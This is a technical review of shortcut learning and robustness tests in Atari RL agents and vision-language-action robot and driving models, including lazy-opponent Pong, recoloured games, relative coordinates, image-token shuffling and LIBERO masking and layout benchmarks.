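In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so its height stays close to the ball's. According to Delfosse and colleagues (2025), PPO agents trained on Pong use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this problem in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They had built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions pass through a layer of readable concepts, including relations between objects, so that people can inspect and correct the policy.

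The intended strategy is for the agent to move its paddle toward the height of the ball. A policy that instead moves it toward the height of the opponent's paddle does about as well, as long as the opponent's paddle stays close to the ball's height.

HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant separates the opponent's height from the ball's. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program holds the opponent at the height where it hit the ball. If the ball climbs one pixel for every two it travels sideways, it is 30 pixels above the opponent after crossing 60 pixels of the screen, so an agent that lines up with the opponent will miss the ball.

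The table gives the scores from the 2025 study. The last column shows the results of applying the study's formula to them, using −20.6 as the random-play score in both versions.

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy opponent | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
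| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

A score of −15 corresponds to losing 21 to 6, so PPO went from winning easily to missing most of the balls it had to return. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent, but agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1, so the ball must provide enough information to play well.

People also lost clearly in both versions. They coped with the change better than PPO did, but their final score on the changed game was close to PPO's and not reliably better.

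The reason IMPALA lost so little is unclear. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) suggest that its training method may produce more general policies. Its network could also matter, but the paper describes PPO's network inconsistently, as the small Atari network in the main text and as an encoder like IMPALA's in an appendix. If the appendix is right, the encoder is unlikely to explain the difference.

### A spatial relation that is still superficial

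An agent that follows the opponent relies on a real spatial relation, the difference in height between the two paddles. This is still a shortcut, because lining up with the opponent works only while the opponent lines up with the ball. It isn't observational overfitting in Song and colleagues' sense, since the opponent's paddle affects the game by returning the ball.

The usual image tests can't detect this shortcut. Shifting the screen or replacing its background leaves both b − p and e − p unchanged, so a policy that uses either difference could pass. Shuffling the patches destroys both differences, so the policy could fail whichever one it uses. Saliency maps don't reveal the shortcut either. According to Delfosse and colleagues (2025), they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like what a good player would attend to, but they don't show how the policy combines the three.

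The lazy opponent is an imperfect test because it also creates situations the agent never saw in training, with the ball far from the opponent. Hiding the opponent removes the cue without giving a false one. The HackAtari paper reports that hiding it also left agents unable to catch the ball. But in newer tests by Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, a convolutional PPO agent scored 17 whether or not the opponent was visible.

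Those agents may never have learned the shortcut. They trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the agents in the 2025 study, although the 2024 agents failed against the lazy opponent after 10 million. Or they may follow the opponent when it is visible and the ball when it isn't. Testing them against the lazy opponent would help distinguish these explanations, but Derstroff and colleagues used only the version with the opponent hidden.

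A cleaner experiment than the lazy opponent would change only the image, by drawing the opponent's paddle at a false height. The agent would be following the opponent if its own paddle moved towards the false height, but not if its paddle kept meeting the ball.

### Changing only the colours

Several variants in the 2025 study change a game's colours but not its rules. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then in the recoloured one.

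| Colour change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random play, recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: agent's boxer red | 92 / −2 | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 | 1 |
| *Breakout*: all blocks red | 123 / 144 | 391 / 413 | 303 / 247 | 1 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball red | 123 / 4 | 391 / 4 | 303 / 76 | 1 |
| *Freeway*: all cars black | 27 / 10 | 31 / 25 | 33 / 28 | 0 |
| *River Raid*: new colours | 14,030 / 439 | 16,186 / 368 | 17,421 / 721 | 1,476 |

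A colour change can hurt an agent's performance as much as a change to the rules. In *River Raid*, where the player flies a jet along a river, all three agents scored worse than random play.

Results on the two *Breakout* variants suggest that a recoloured object's role can matter more than its size. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks. Recolouring the blocks had little effect on PPO, even though they cover far more of the screen than the ball and paddle. Recolouring the ball and paddle reduced PPO's score by 99%. In KAGE-Bench, by contrast, changes to large surfaces did more damage than a change to the small player.

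Some of these losses may come from missing information, because the PPO agents receive greyscale images, in which a recoloured boxer could have nearly the same brightness as the floor of the ring. People played in colour, so their results don't show whether the agents could still see everything. This explanation is unlikely for *Freeway*, because PPO agents trained with cars of a single colour scored 32.7 in the 2024 experiments, slightly more than agents in the original game. Training agents on the changed versions of *Boxing* and *Breakout* would show how much of the loss in those games comes from poor visibility.

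### Does object-centred input solve the problem?

Object-centred agents receive information about objects instead of the full image, so colours and backgrounds should matter much less to them. Some get a list of positions and object types, while others get a picture in which a program has blanked out everything except the objects.

Changing colours had little effect on a PPO agent whose input was masked to show only where the objects are. It scored 96 in *Boxing* with either colour of boxer, and its *River Raid* score fell from 7,958 to 7,850. In the original *River Raid* it scored half as much as the pixel-based agent, but it had trained for a fifth as many frames. Masking also helped against the lazy opponent in *Pong*, where this agent scored 12 and the pixel-based one −15.

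Changes to the rules were much harder for object-centred agents. In *Freeway* with all cars stopped, where the chicken can just walk across, the masked agent's score fell from 33 to 0, while people's scores rose from 18 to 36. SCoBots were the most robust object-centred agents overall, with losses under 30% on nine of the 15 games, but they also failed on some of the simpler versions. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) conclude that object-centred input helps but isn't enough.

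In Pong, symbolic agents, which receive a list of objects instead of pixels, also learned the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The list includes the opponent's vertical position as a number, so following the opponent is as easy to learn as following the ball. SCoBots helped correct the shortcut because people could read and revise the policy's concepts, not simply because the agent received objects.

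In the newer study, two object-based agents depended on the opponent more than the pixel-based agent did. When the opponent disappeared, the transformer agent's score fell from 18 to −20 and the fully connected agent's fell from 18 to −19. Versions of the same agents that used relative coordinates kept their scores. The reason isn't obvious, since relative coordinates provide the opponent's height as directly as the ball's.

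### Shifted screens and reordered lists

Derstroff and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether absolute coordinates make object-based agents fragile. They trained five kinds of PPO agent on 13 Atari games, with five runs each:

- PPO-CNN is the usual convolutional agent and receives pixels.
- PPObj is a fully connected network that receives a list of objects with their absolute positions and velocities.
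- PPObj-ORCA is the same network with positions and velocities relative to one chosen object, the anchor.
- OCT is a transformer that receives absolute positions and velocities.
- ORBiT is the same transformer with relative ones.

The translation test trims part of the empty border around the game, which shifts the content without cutting any of it or changing the relative positions within the scene. For the object-based agents, the team added the same offset to every object's coordinates. Three games fill the whole screen, so this test covers only ten.

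The shuffle test changes the order of the object list but leaves the scene unchanged. Each object keeps its coordinates when its place in the list changes, so a network can ignore the order without losing any information about layout. This makes the test very different from the shuffled patches that AttentionNeuron was given in Pong.

The team measured retained performance as (score in the test − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score). The table gives approximate averages over games, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

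| Agent | Shifted content | Reordered list | HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-CNN | 12% | Not applicable | 93% |
| PPObj | 56% | 7–15% | 38% |
| PPObj-ORCA | 95% | 7–15% | 93% |
| OCT | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| ORBiT | 99% | 100% | 96% |

The convolutional agent lost most of its performance even though the objects kept their positions relative to each other. Its score in Pong fell from 17 to −19. A patch-shuffle test would therefore add little for this agent. A pooled encoder might lose less performance, since it responded less to shifted fish in *Bigfish*.

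OCT's result helps to interpret this failure because the shift changed only the numbers in its input and introduced no unfamiliar edges or textures, yet OCT lost half its performance. Dependence on absolute position can therefore seriously reduce performance even when the agent receives the exact position of every object.

Moving a single part of the scene can also lower an agent's score. In *Space Invaders*, the 2025 study moved the protective shields one pixel to the right, and DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. After a three-pixel move, it was 475. PPO scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 after the one-pixel move and 1,158 after the three-pixel move, so this sensitivity differs greatly between agents. Moving the shields also slightly changes the game, because they block shots.

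The convolutional agent looks much better in the HackAtari column than in the 2025 results, partly because the tests differ. Derstroff and colleagues used one variant for each of ten games, and none was a colour change that had caused large losses. The average also hides failures on individual games. In *Ms. Pac-Man* with a new maze, PPO-CNN fell from 3,907 to 466 and ORBiT from 2,449 to 214, so relative coordinates did not help with the new layout.

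### What relative coordinates guarantee

ORBiT's coordinates come from subtracting the position of the anchor, usually the object that the player controls. If object i is at pᵢ and the anchor at p₀, the agent receives pᵢ − p₀. When the whole scene moves by b, the new value is

(pᵢ + b) − (p₀ + b) = pᵢ − p₀.

The agent receives the same input as before, so it must give each action the same probability as before. Subtracting the anchor's velocity from every object's velocity doesn't affect this. The change of coordinates also preserves the relations between other objects, because (pᵢ − p₀) − (pⱼ − p₀) = pᵢ − pⱼ.

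ORBiT's 99% in the translation test is therefore not evidence of what it learned. The small difference from 100% comes from chance variation between episodes. Its shuffle test result is not evidence of what it learned either, because the transformer has no position codes for the object list and averages its outputs over all objects.

The guarantee depends on the program that finds the objects. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions from the console's memory and added the shift afterwards. A system with a camera would have to find the same objects in the shifted picture, and it might miss one if the background or a colour changed. An error in the anchor's position would alter the coordinates of every other object. The team acknowledges assuming perfect object extraction, so its results don't show how a complete vision system would handle altered images.

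The anchor must also be present at every step, and a person has to choose it. The team tested different anchors in *Tag*, a simple game where the player chases a moving target among distractors. ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark. OCT, which uses absolute coordinates, made 1.8. The landmark protects against shifts as well as the player does, so insensitivity to shifts can't explain ORBiT's success in this game. The benefit seems to come from giving the network the relation it needs to choose its next action.

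Relative coordinates also omit the anchor's position on the screen. An agent can recover it from fixed objects such as walls, if the list includes them. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the missing position explains why ORBiT scored only 13 in the original Pong, while OCT scored 18. But PPObj-ORCA scored 18 despite using relative coordinates, so the missing position can't be the whole explanation.

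## Shuffled and masked camera images in vision-language-action models

Most VLAs learn by imitation, not from rewards. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Researchers start from a vision-language model with billions of weights, fine-tune it on large collections of robot recordings, then fine-tune it again on a few demonstrations of the target task. Besides the camera image, a VLA receives an instruction in words and often numbers that describe the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. A weak reaction to a shuffled image may therefore only mean that the model makes little use of its camera.

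### Shuffled tokens in a driving model

He and colleagues applied their shuffles to Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with three billion weights. At each time step, the model predicts the car's path from one front-camera picture and a text prompt that lists the car's current state and its movements over the past three seconds. The team changed the picture or its tokens at test time, without retraining the model.

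The open-loop evaluation used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured how far the predicted positions were from the recorded ones 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. The closed-loop evaluation used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car in dangerous situations, and ran each scenario 30 times. A higher NeuroNCAP score means safer driving. The evaluation also gave a run zero points if the car left the drivable area.

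In the table, global (or content-only) shuffling moves the tokens' content, positional shuffling moves their position codes, and block-wise shuffling moves groups of neighbouring tokens.

| Change | Mean path error | Safety score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Global shuffling | 0.318 m (+2.2%) | 1.446 (−7.0%) | 78.0% |
| Positional shuffling | 0.317 m (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4% |
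| Block-wise shuffling, size 4 | 0.322 m (+3.5%) | 1.538 (−1.1%) | 76.4% |
| Block-wise shuffling, size 8 | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |
| Random noise in place of the picture | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| No picture | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |

The two evaluations rank the four shuffles in opposite orders. Positional shuffling produced the smallest path error in the open-loop evaluation but the lowest safety score. Block-wise shuffling with size 8 produced the largest path error but the highest safety score, so someone with only the open-loop results would have wrongly picked it as the most harmful.

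He and colleagues conclude from the difference between positional and global shuffling that disturbing the position codes matters more than reordering the content. This is doubtful, because the two shuffles differ only in the order in which the language model processes the tokens. Chance could also explain the difference. The team also removed tokens with FastV, a method that selects them by estimated importance. Removing half of the tokens lowered the safety score by 17.4%, but removing three quarters lowered it by only 5.0%. It is hard to see why losing more of the picture should help, so differences of about ten percentage points may be noise. The study covers one model and gives no error bars.

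### Why path error and safety disagree

Removing the picture altogether raised the path error by only 2.2 centimetres. Over three seconds, a car usually continues much as it has been moving, so the past movements in the prompt predict most of the recorded path. Because the predictions depend so little on the picture, shuffling it can't make them much worse. Even so, the shuffles raised the error by between about a quarter and two thirds as much as removing the picture did.

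In the closed-loop test, past movements can be misleading. In an example from He and colleagues, a stationary vehicle is on the path the car took in the original recording. Continuing as before would give a low error in the open-loop test, but in the closed-loop test it causes a crash, and only the camera image shows the danger. The team says the two tests disagree because past movements keep open-loop predictions stable, while interactive driving requires constant feedback between perception and action.

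In this example, the model braked when given the full image and didn't react without an image. It still braked when the tokens were globally shuffled, and more strongly than when a random 75% of them were missing. Braking may only require detecting a vehicle close ahead, whereas steering around it would require its location. But this is one run of one scenario, and the shuffled tokens may still contain some information about the original layout.

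### A baseline that already crashes in most runs

The model collided in 76.6% of runs with an intact picture and in 79.3% without one. Because the picture lowered the collision rate by only 2.7 percentage points, shuffling it could remove only a small benefit. The same shuffle could increase collisions far more in a model that normally avoided most of them.

One way to allow for this is to treat the no-picture score as zero and the normal score as one. By that measure, global shuffling removed 48% of the picture's benefit, and positional shuffling removed 108%, which made the picture no more useful than no picture. These percentages are much larger than the 7.0% and 15.8% in the table, but less reliable. The picture's benefit is only 0.227 points on the safety score, so a little noise in any of the scores would change the percentages a lot.

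Distorting the picture can also lower the score more than removing it. When the team shrank the picture by 90% in each direction and enlarged it again, the safety score fell by 31.5%, more than twice the loss from removing the picture. This blurs the picture but keeps its large-scale layout, so the model must either have been misled by what remained or have needed fine detail to interpret it. Shuffled tokens may also mislead the model, in which case the drop in score from shuffling reflects both missing and false information.

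He and colleagues suggest that the score was higher with large blocks because the model treated the fragmented scene as more complex and drove more cautiously. Fewer collisions don't always mean better perception. When pure noise replaced the picture, collisions fell to 73.7%, but the share of runs in which the car left the drivable area rose from 1.5% to 5.4%. Comparing the car's speed with and without shuffling would show whether caution explains the higher score.

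### Shuffled and blank images on robot arms

Zeng and She used shuffled and blank images as controls in a study of image encoders for robot arms. They worked with two models, π0.5 (3.3 billion weights) and SmolVLA (450 million). In both, they replaced the original encoder with a pretrained one called SigLIP and trained only a small linear layer connecting it to the rest of the model.

The tasks came from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Its object suite keeps the layout fixed and varies the object the robot must pick up. The spatial suite keeps the same objects but varies their positions.

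Zeng and She set every pixel to zero for the blank-image baseline and moved each image's pixels to random places for the shuffled-image baseline. Shuffling pixels is much more destructive than shuffling patches, because it removes local content as well as layout and leaves only the overall mix of colours. Zeng and She made both changes during training as well as testing, so the connecting layer could adapt to them.

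If M is the mean squared error of the predicted actions with normal images, the two gaps are

vision gap = (M_blank − M) / M

shuffle gap = (M_shuffled − M) / M.

| Model and suite | Error, normal | Error, shuffled | Error, blank | Shuffle gap | Vision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, object | 0.02097 | 0.02562 | 0.04100 | 22.18% | 95.54% |
| π0.5, spatial | 0.02747 | 0.02854 | 0.04135 | 3.90% | 50.54% |
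| SmolVLA, object | 0.06097 | 0.09216 | 0.07638 | 51.16% | 25.28% |
| SmolVLA, spatial | 0.06824 | 0.10133 | 0.07696 | 48.49% | 12.77% |

π0.5 performed much better with a shuffled image than with a blank one. Shuffling reduced the image's contribution by 23% on the object suite and 8% on the spatial suite. Zeng and She conclude that on the spatial suite the encoder mainly supplies general image statistics, such as the distribution of colours.

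SmolVLA performed worse with shuffled images than with blank ones. The researchers take this as evidence that SmolVLA uses the real connection between image locations and actions. They argue that the policy can learn to ignore the constant signal from a blank image but has to integrate the changing, misleading signal from a shuffled one.

But the connecting layer also trained on shuffled images, so in principle it could have learned to suppress most of that signal. The extra error shows that it didn't do so in 2,000 training steps, but doesn't measure how much SmolVLA uses layout in a normal image. SmolVLA's small vision gaps suggest that the whole image, including its layout, improved predictions only modestly. The contrast with π0.5 is also hard to attribute to size, since the two models differ in their language models, training data and number of image tokens.

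### Does a small shuffle gap mean that layout is unused?

The 3.90% gap on the spatial suite is too small to interpret with confidence. It is a difference of 0.0011 from a single run, and the error of π0.5 on that suite had a standard deviation of 0.0014 across three training runs with normal images. The gap on the object suite, 0.0047, is about three times the variation between runs there.

The connecting layer trained on the shuffled images, so even a reliably small gap would show only that the model can learn to predict the recorded actions without the layout. The model might still use the layout when the images are intact.

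It is also odd that the gap was smallest on the suite in which object positions vary. This may be because each instruction is paired with much the same arrangement of objects in every demonstration. The model could then learn roughly where to reach from the instruction and would need the image only for small corrections. Such corrections have little effect on an error averaged over sequences of 50 actions, but they can determine whether the gripper closes around a bowl or beside it.

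*Let It Be Simple* (2026) shows that open-loop error, which measures how closely a policy matches recorded demonstrations, can completely miss the importance of an input. The input in this experiment was the set of numbers describing the arm's state, rather than the image. A LIBERO policy without these numbers had an open-loop error 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the full policy, but it often failed when it controlled the arm. The researchers restored the exact situations just before or during the grasp in failed attempts and let each policy continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% and 91.7% of these cases, while the policy without state numbers succeeded in 5.6%.

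Layout could matter as much as the arm's state and still have little effect on open-loop error. *Patch Policy* gives some reason to expect this, since its robots did far worse at placing several objects when given averaged patch features.

Zeng and She could not run a useful closed-loop test, because the published models had been trained on a different robot arm and almost never succeeded in LIBERO. They present their results as an offline diagnostic and make no claims about success rates.

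*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests of a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO. When the researchers blocked the part of the model that produces actions from attending to the image tokens, success on the spatial suite fell from 98.5% to zero. When they blocked the text instead, success was 99.0%. This shows that π0.5 can depend entirely on its image tokens in a suite where the shuffled-image test found almost no effect, though it doesn't separate layout from local content.

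### Painting over objects, the robot and the background

Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the camera images while the robot was working. They had three ways of covering a region:

- They painted it in a colour estimated from the background, which hides both what is there and where it is.
- They painted it black, which hides its appearance but can leave a visible outline.
- They turned it into a coarse mosaic, which removes fine detail but keeps rough colours and shapes.

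The table shows the average drop in success rate across four LIBERO suites, in percentage points. With intact images, π0.5 succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, OpenVLA in 69.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT in 96.2%. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions.

| Region and cover | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
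| Target object, black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| Gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| Whole robot, black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
| Background, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Background, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

Comparing the masks helps to separate the effect of an object's location from that of its appearance. Replacing the target object with a black shape instead of removing it from the image reduced OpenVLA's performance loss by two thirds, π0.5's by 40% and OpenVLA-OFT's by about a fifth. OpenVLA can therefore often complete a task using the target's outline without its colours or texture, while OpenVLA-OFT depends more on appearance.

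The difference is even larger for the gripper. Hiding it completely reduced the success of π0.5 and OpenVLA by more than half, but painting it black lowered their success by less than nine points. Both seem to rely much more on the gripper's location than on its normal appearance. Shi and colleagues interpret π0.5's losses as reliance on the geometry between the gripper and the object, meaning their relative arrangement. The test doesn't rule out reliance on absolute position, because hiding the gripper removes both its location in the frame and its location relative to the object. Hiding the gripper had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, perhaps because that policy receives the arm's position as numbers and depends less on the image for it.

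OpenVLA failed almost completely when the whole robot was masked in the camera image, even when the mask was black. An image with a large black shape in place of the robot is very different from anything in training, and this may have been enough to disrupt the model. Missing information about the robot's location is an unlikely explanation, because the outline of the black shape still shows where the robot is.

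The authors conclude that the policies use the layout of the scene as well as the objects and the robot, because covering the background reduced average success in every model. The evidence for this is weak. The cover leaves the target object and the robot in place, and so preserves the arrangement that matters most for the task. It removes the table, the surroundings and possibly some of the other objects. The models may have used these as landmarks, or the large black area may have disrupted their encoders, as a new background did with KAGE-Bench agents trained on black backgrounds. The mosaic results fit either explanation, since a mosaic keeps the coarse layout and is also closer to a normal image than the black cover is.

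Small differences in the table should be read with caution. In the same paper's attention experiments, π0.5 averaged 96.9% with intact images, ten points more than in the masking experiments. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than several of the losses in the table.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57% of attempts on the object suite when the target was not visible against the background colour. Since the layout of that suite is fixed, the model may have learned where to reach without seeing the target. Testing this requires moving the objects.

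### New backgrounds and moved objects in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the LIBERO scenes in seven ways and tests ten VLAs in closed loop. Background variants change the textures and materials of the table and the surroundings. Layout variants add distracting objects or move the target object. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 variants, of which 1,076 change the background and 1,525 change the layout. Under the benchmark's official protocol, a model trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

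The table gives success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Original scenes | New backgrounds | Changed layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 50.5% | 63.9% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 90.4% | 76.5% |

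The ten models lost an average of 23 points with new backgrounds and 30 with changed layouts, though four of them lost more with new backgrounds. Fei and colleagues describe the models as relatively insensitive to backgrounds, which fits OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA but not WorldVLA, which lost 65 points, or OpenVLA, which lost 51. The three models with the largest background losses, WorldVLA, OpenVLA and Nora, don't use a camera on the robot's wrist. But a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost only 2.8 points, so the missing camera can't be the whole explanation.

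The team then tested the two kinds of layout change separately. Adding distracting objects had little effect on five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target object lowered success much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised positions and do not really recognise the objects. Changing the instruction to name a different object in the same scene gave further support for this conclusion. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

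Memorised positions can't fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's results. Hiding the target lowered its success rate by 60 points in the masking experiments, which would hardly matter to a model that only reached for a learned location. It also kept a 77% success rate under changed layouts. It may have learned roughly where to reach and used the image to complete the movement, which would work as long as the object stayed near its usual place.

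Moving an object also changes the movement the arm has to make, so a policy could locate the object correctly and still fail because it never practised reaching there. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) separates failures to grasp from failures to choose the right object by recording both whether the robot grasped any object and whether it picked up the one in the instruction. As the objects' positions varied more, SmolVLA's success with the instructed object fell faster than its ability to grasp something. With fully random positions, success with the instructed object almost disappeared. The policy had apparently used the approximate region of the table to select the object, so at least part of the problem is choosing the target.

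LIBERO-Plus also changes the angle, position and field of view of the external camera. This is the benchmark's closest equivalent to shifting an Atari screen, because the scene itself stays the same while nearly everything moves in the image. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 1.1%. OpenVLA-OFT kept 59.7% with a wrist camera but only 16.8% without one. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its image shows where an object is relative to the gripper even when the external camera changes. A new viewpoint also changes the apparent shapes and sizes of objects, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of absolute position in the frame.

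More recent models handle new backgrounds well but still fail more often on new layouts. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 94.1% of background variants but only 58.4% of layout variants. π0.5 did even better on the background variants. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 93.3% and 82.1%, respectively, for a model that describes movements in a local coordinate frame computed from the current observation, instead of along the fixed axes of the workspace. The local frame resembles the relative coordinates that made Atari agents insensitive to shifts, although the paper reports its largest improvements for changes of camera and starting pose.

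### What a closed-loop shuffle test would need

Closed-loop success is a better measure than open-loop error only if the scenes vary enough to make the camera necessary. In standard LIBERO scenes, the small policy in *Let It Be Simple* succeeded in 82.2% to 96.0% of attempts on three suites without any images, and in 31.8% on the suite with long tasks. Fei and colleagues measured nearly zero success when they gave trained models black frames in place of every camera image. Differences in training could explain the contrast, since a policy trained without images can learn to make full use of its other inputs, while a policy trained with images has not needed to rely on those inputs alone. A patch-shuffle test on standard LIBERO could therefore underestimate the value of layout if the policy adapts to the shuffle, or overestimate it if the shuffled images disrupt the policy.

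Zeng and She propose patch-level shuffling and closed-loop evaluation as next steps. Combining them with moved objects would make it harder for a policy to succeed from memory. Restoring saved situations could also limit the accumulation of errors. An experimenter could let the robot work normally up to the grasp, shuffle the patches for a few steps, then restore the normal image and see whether the robot still completes the task. Repeating this at different stages would show when the policy relies on the image's layout. Replacing the shuffle with a mosaic for the same number of steps would help control for unfamiliar input.
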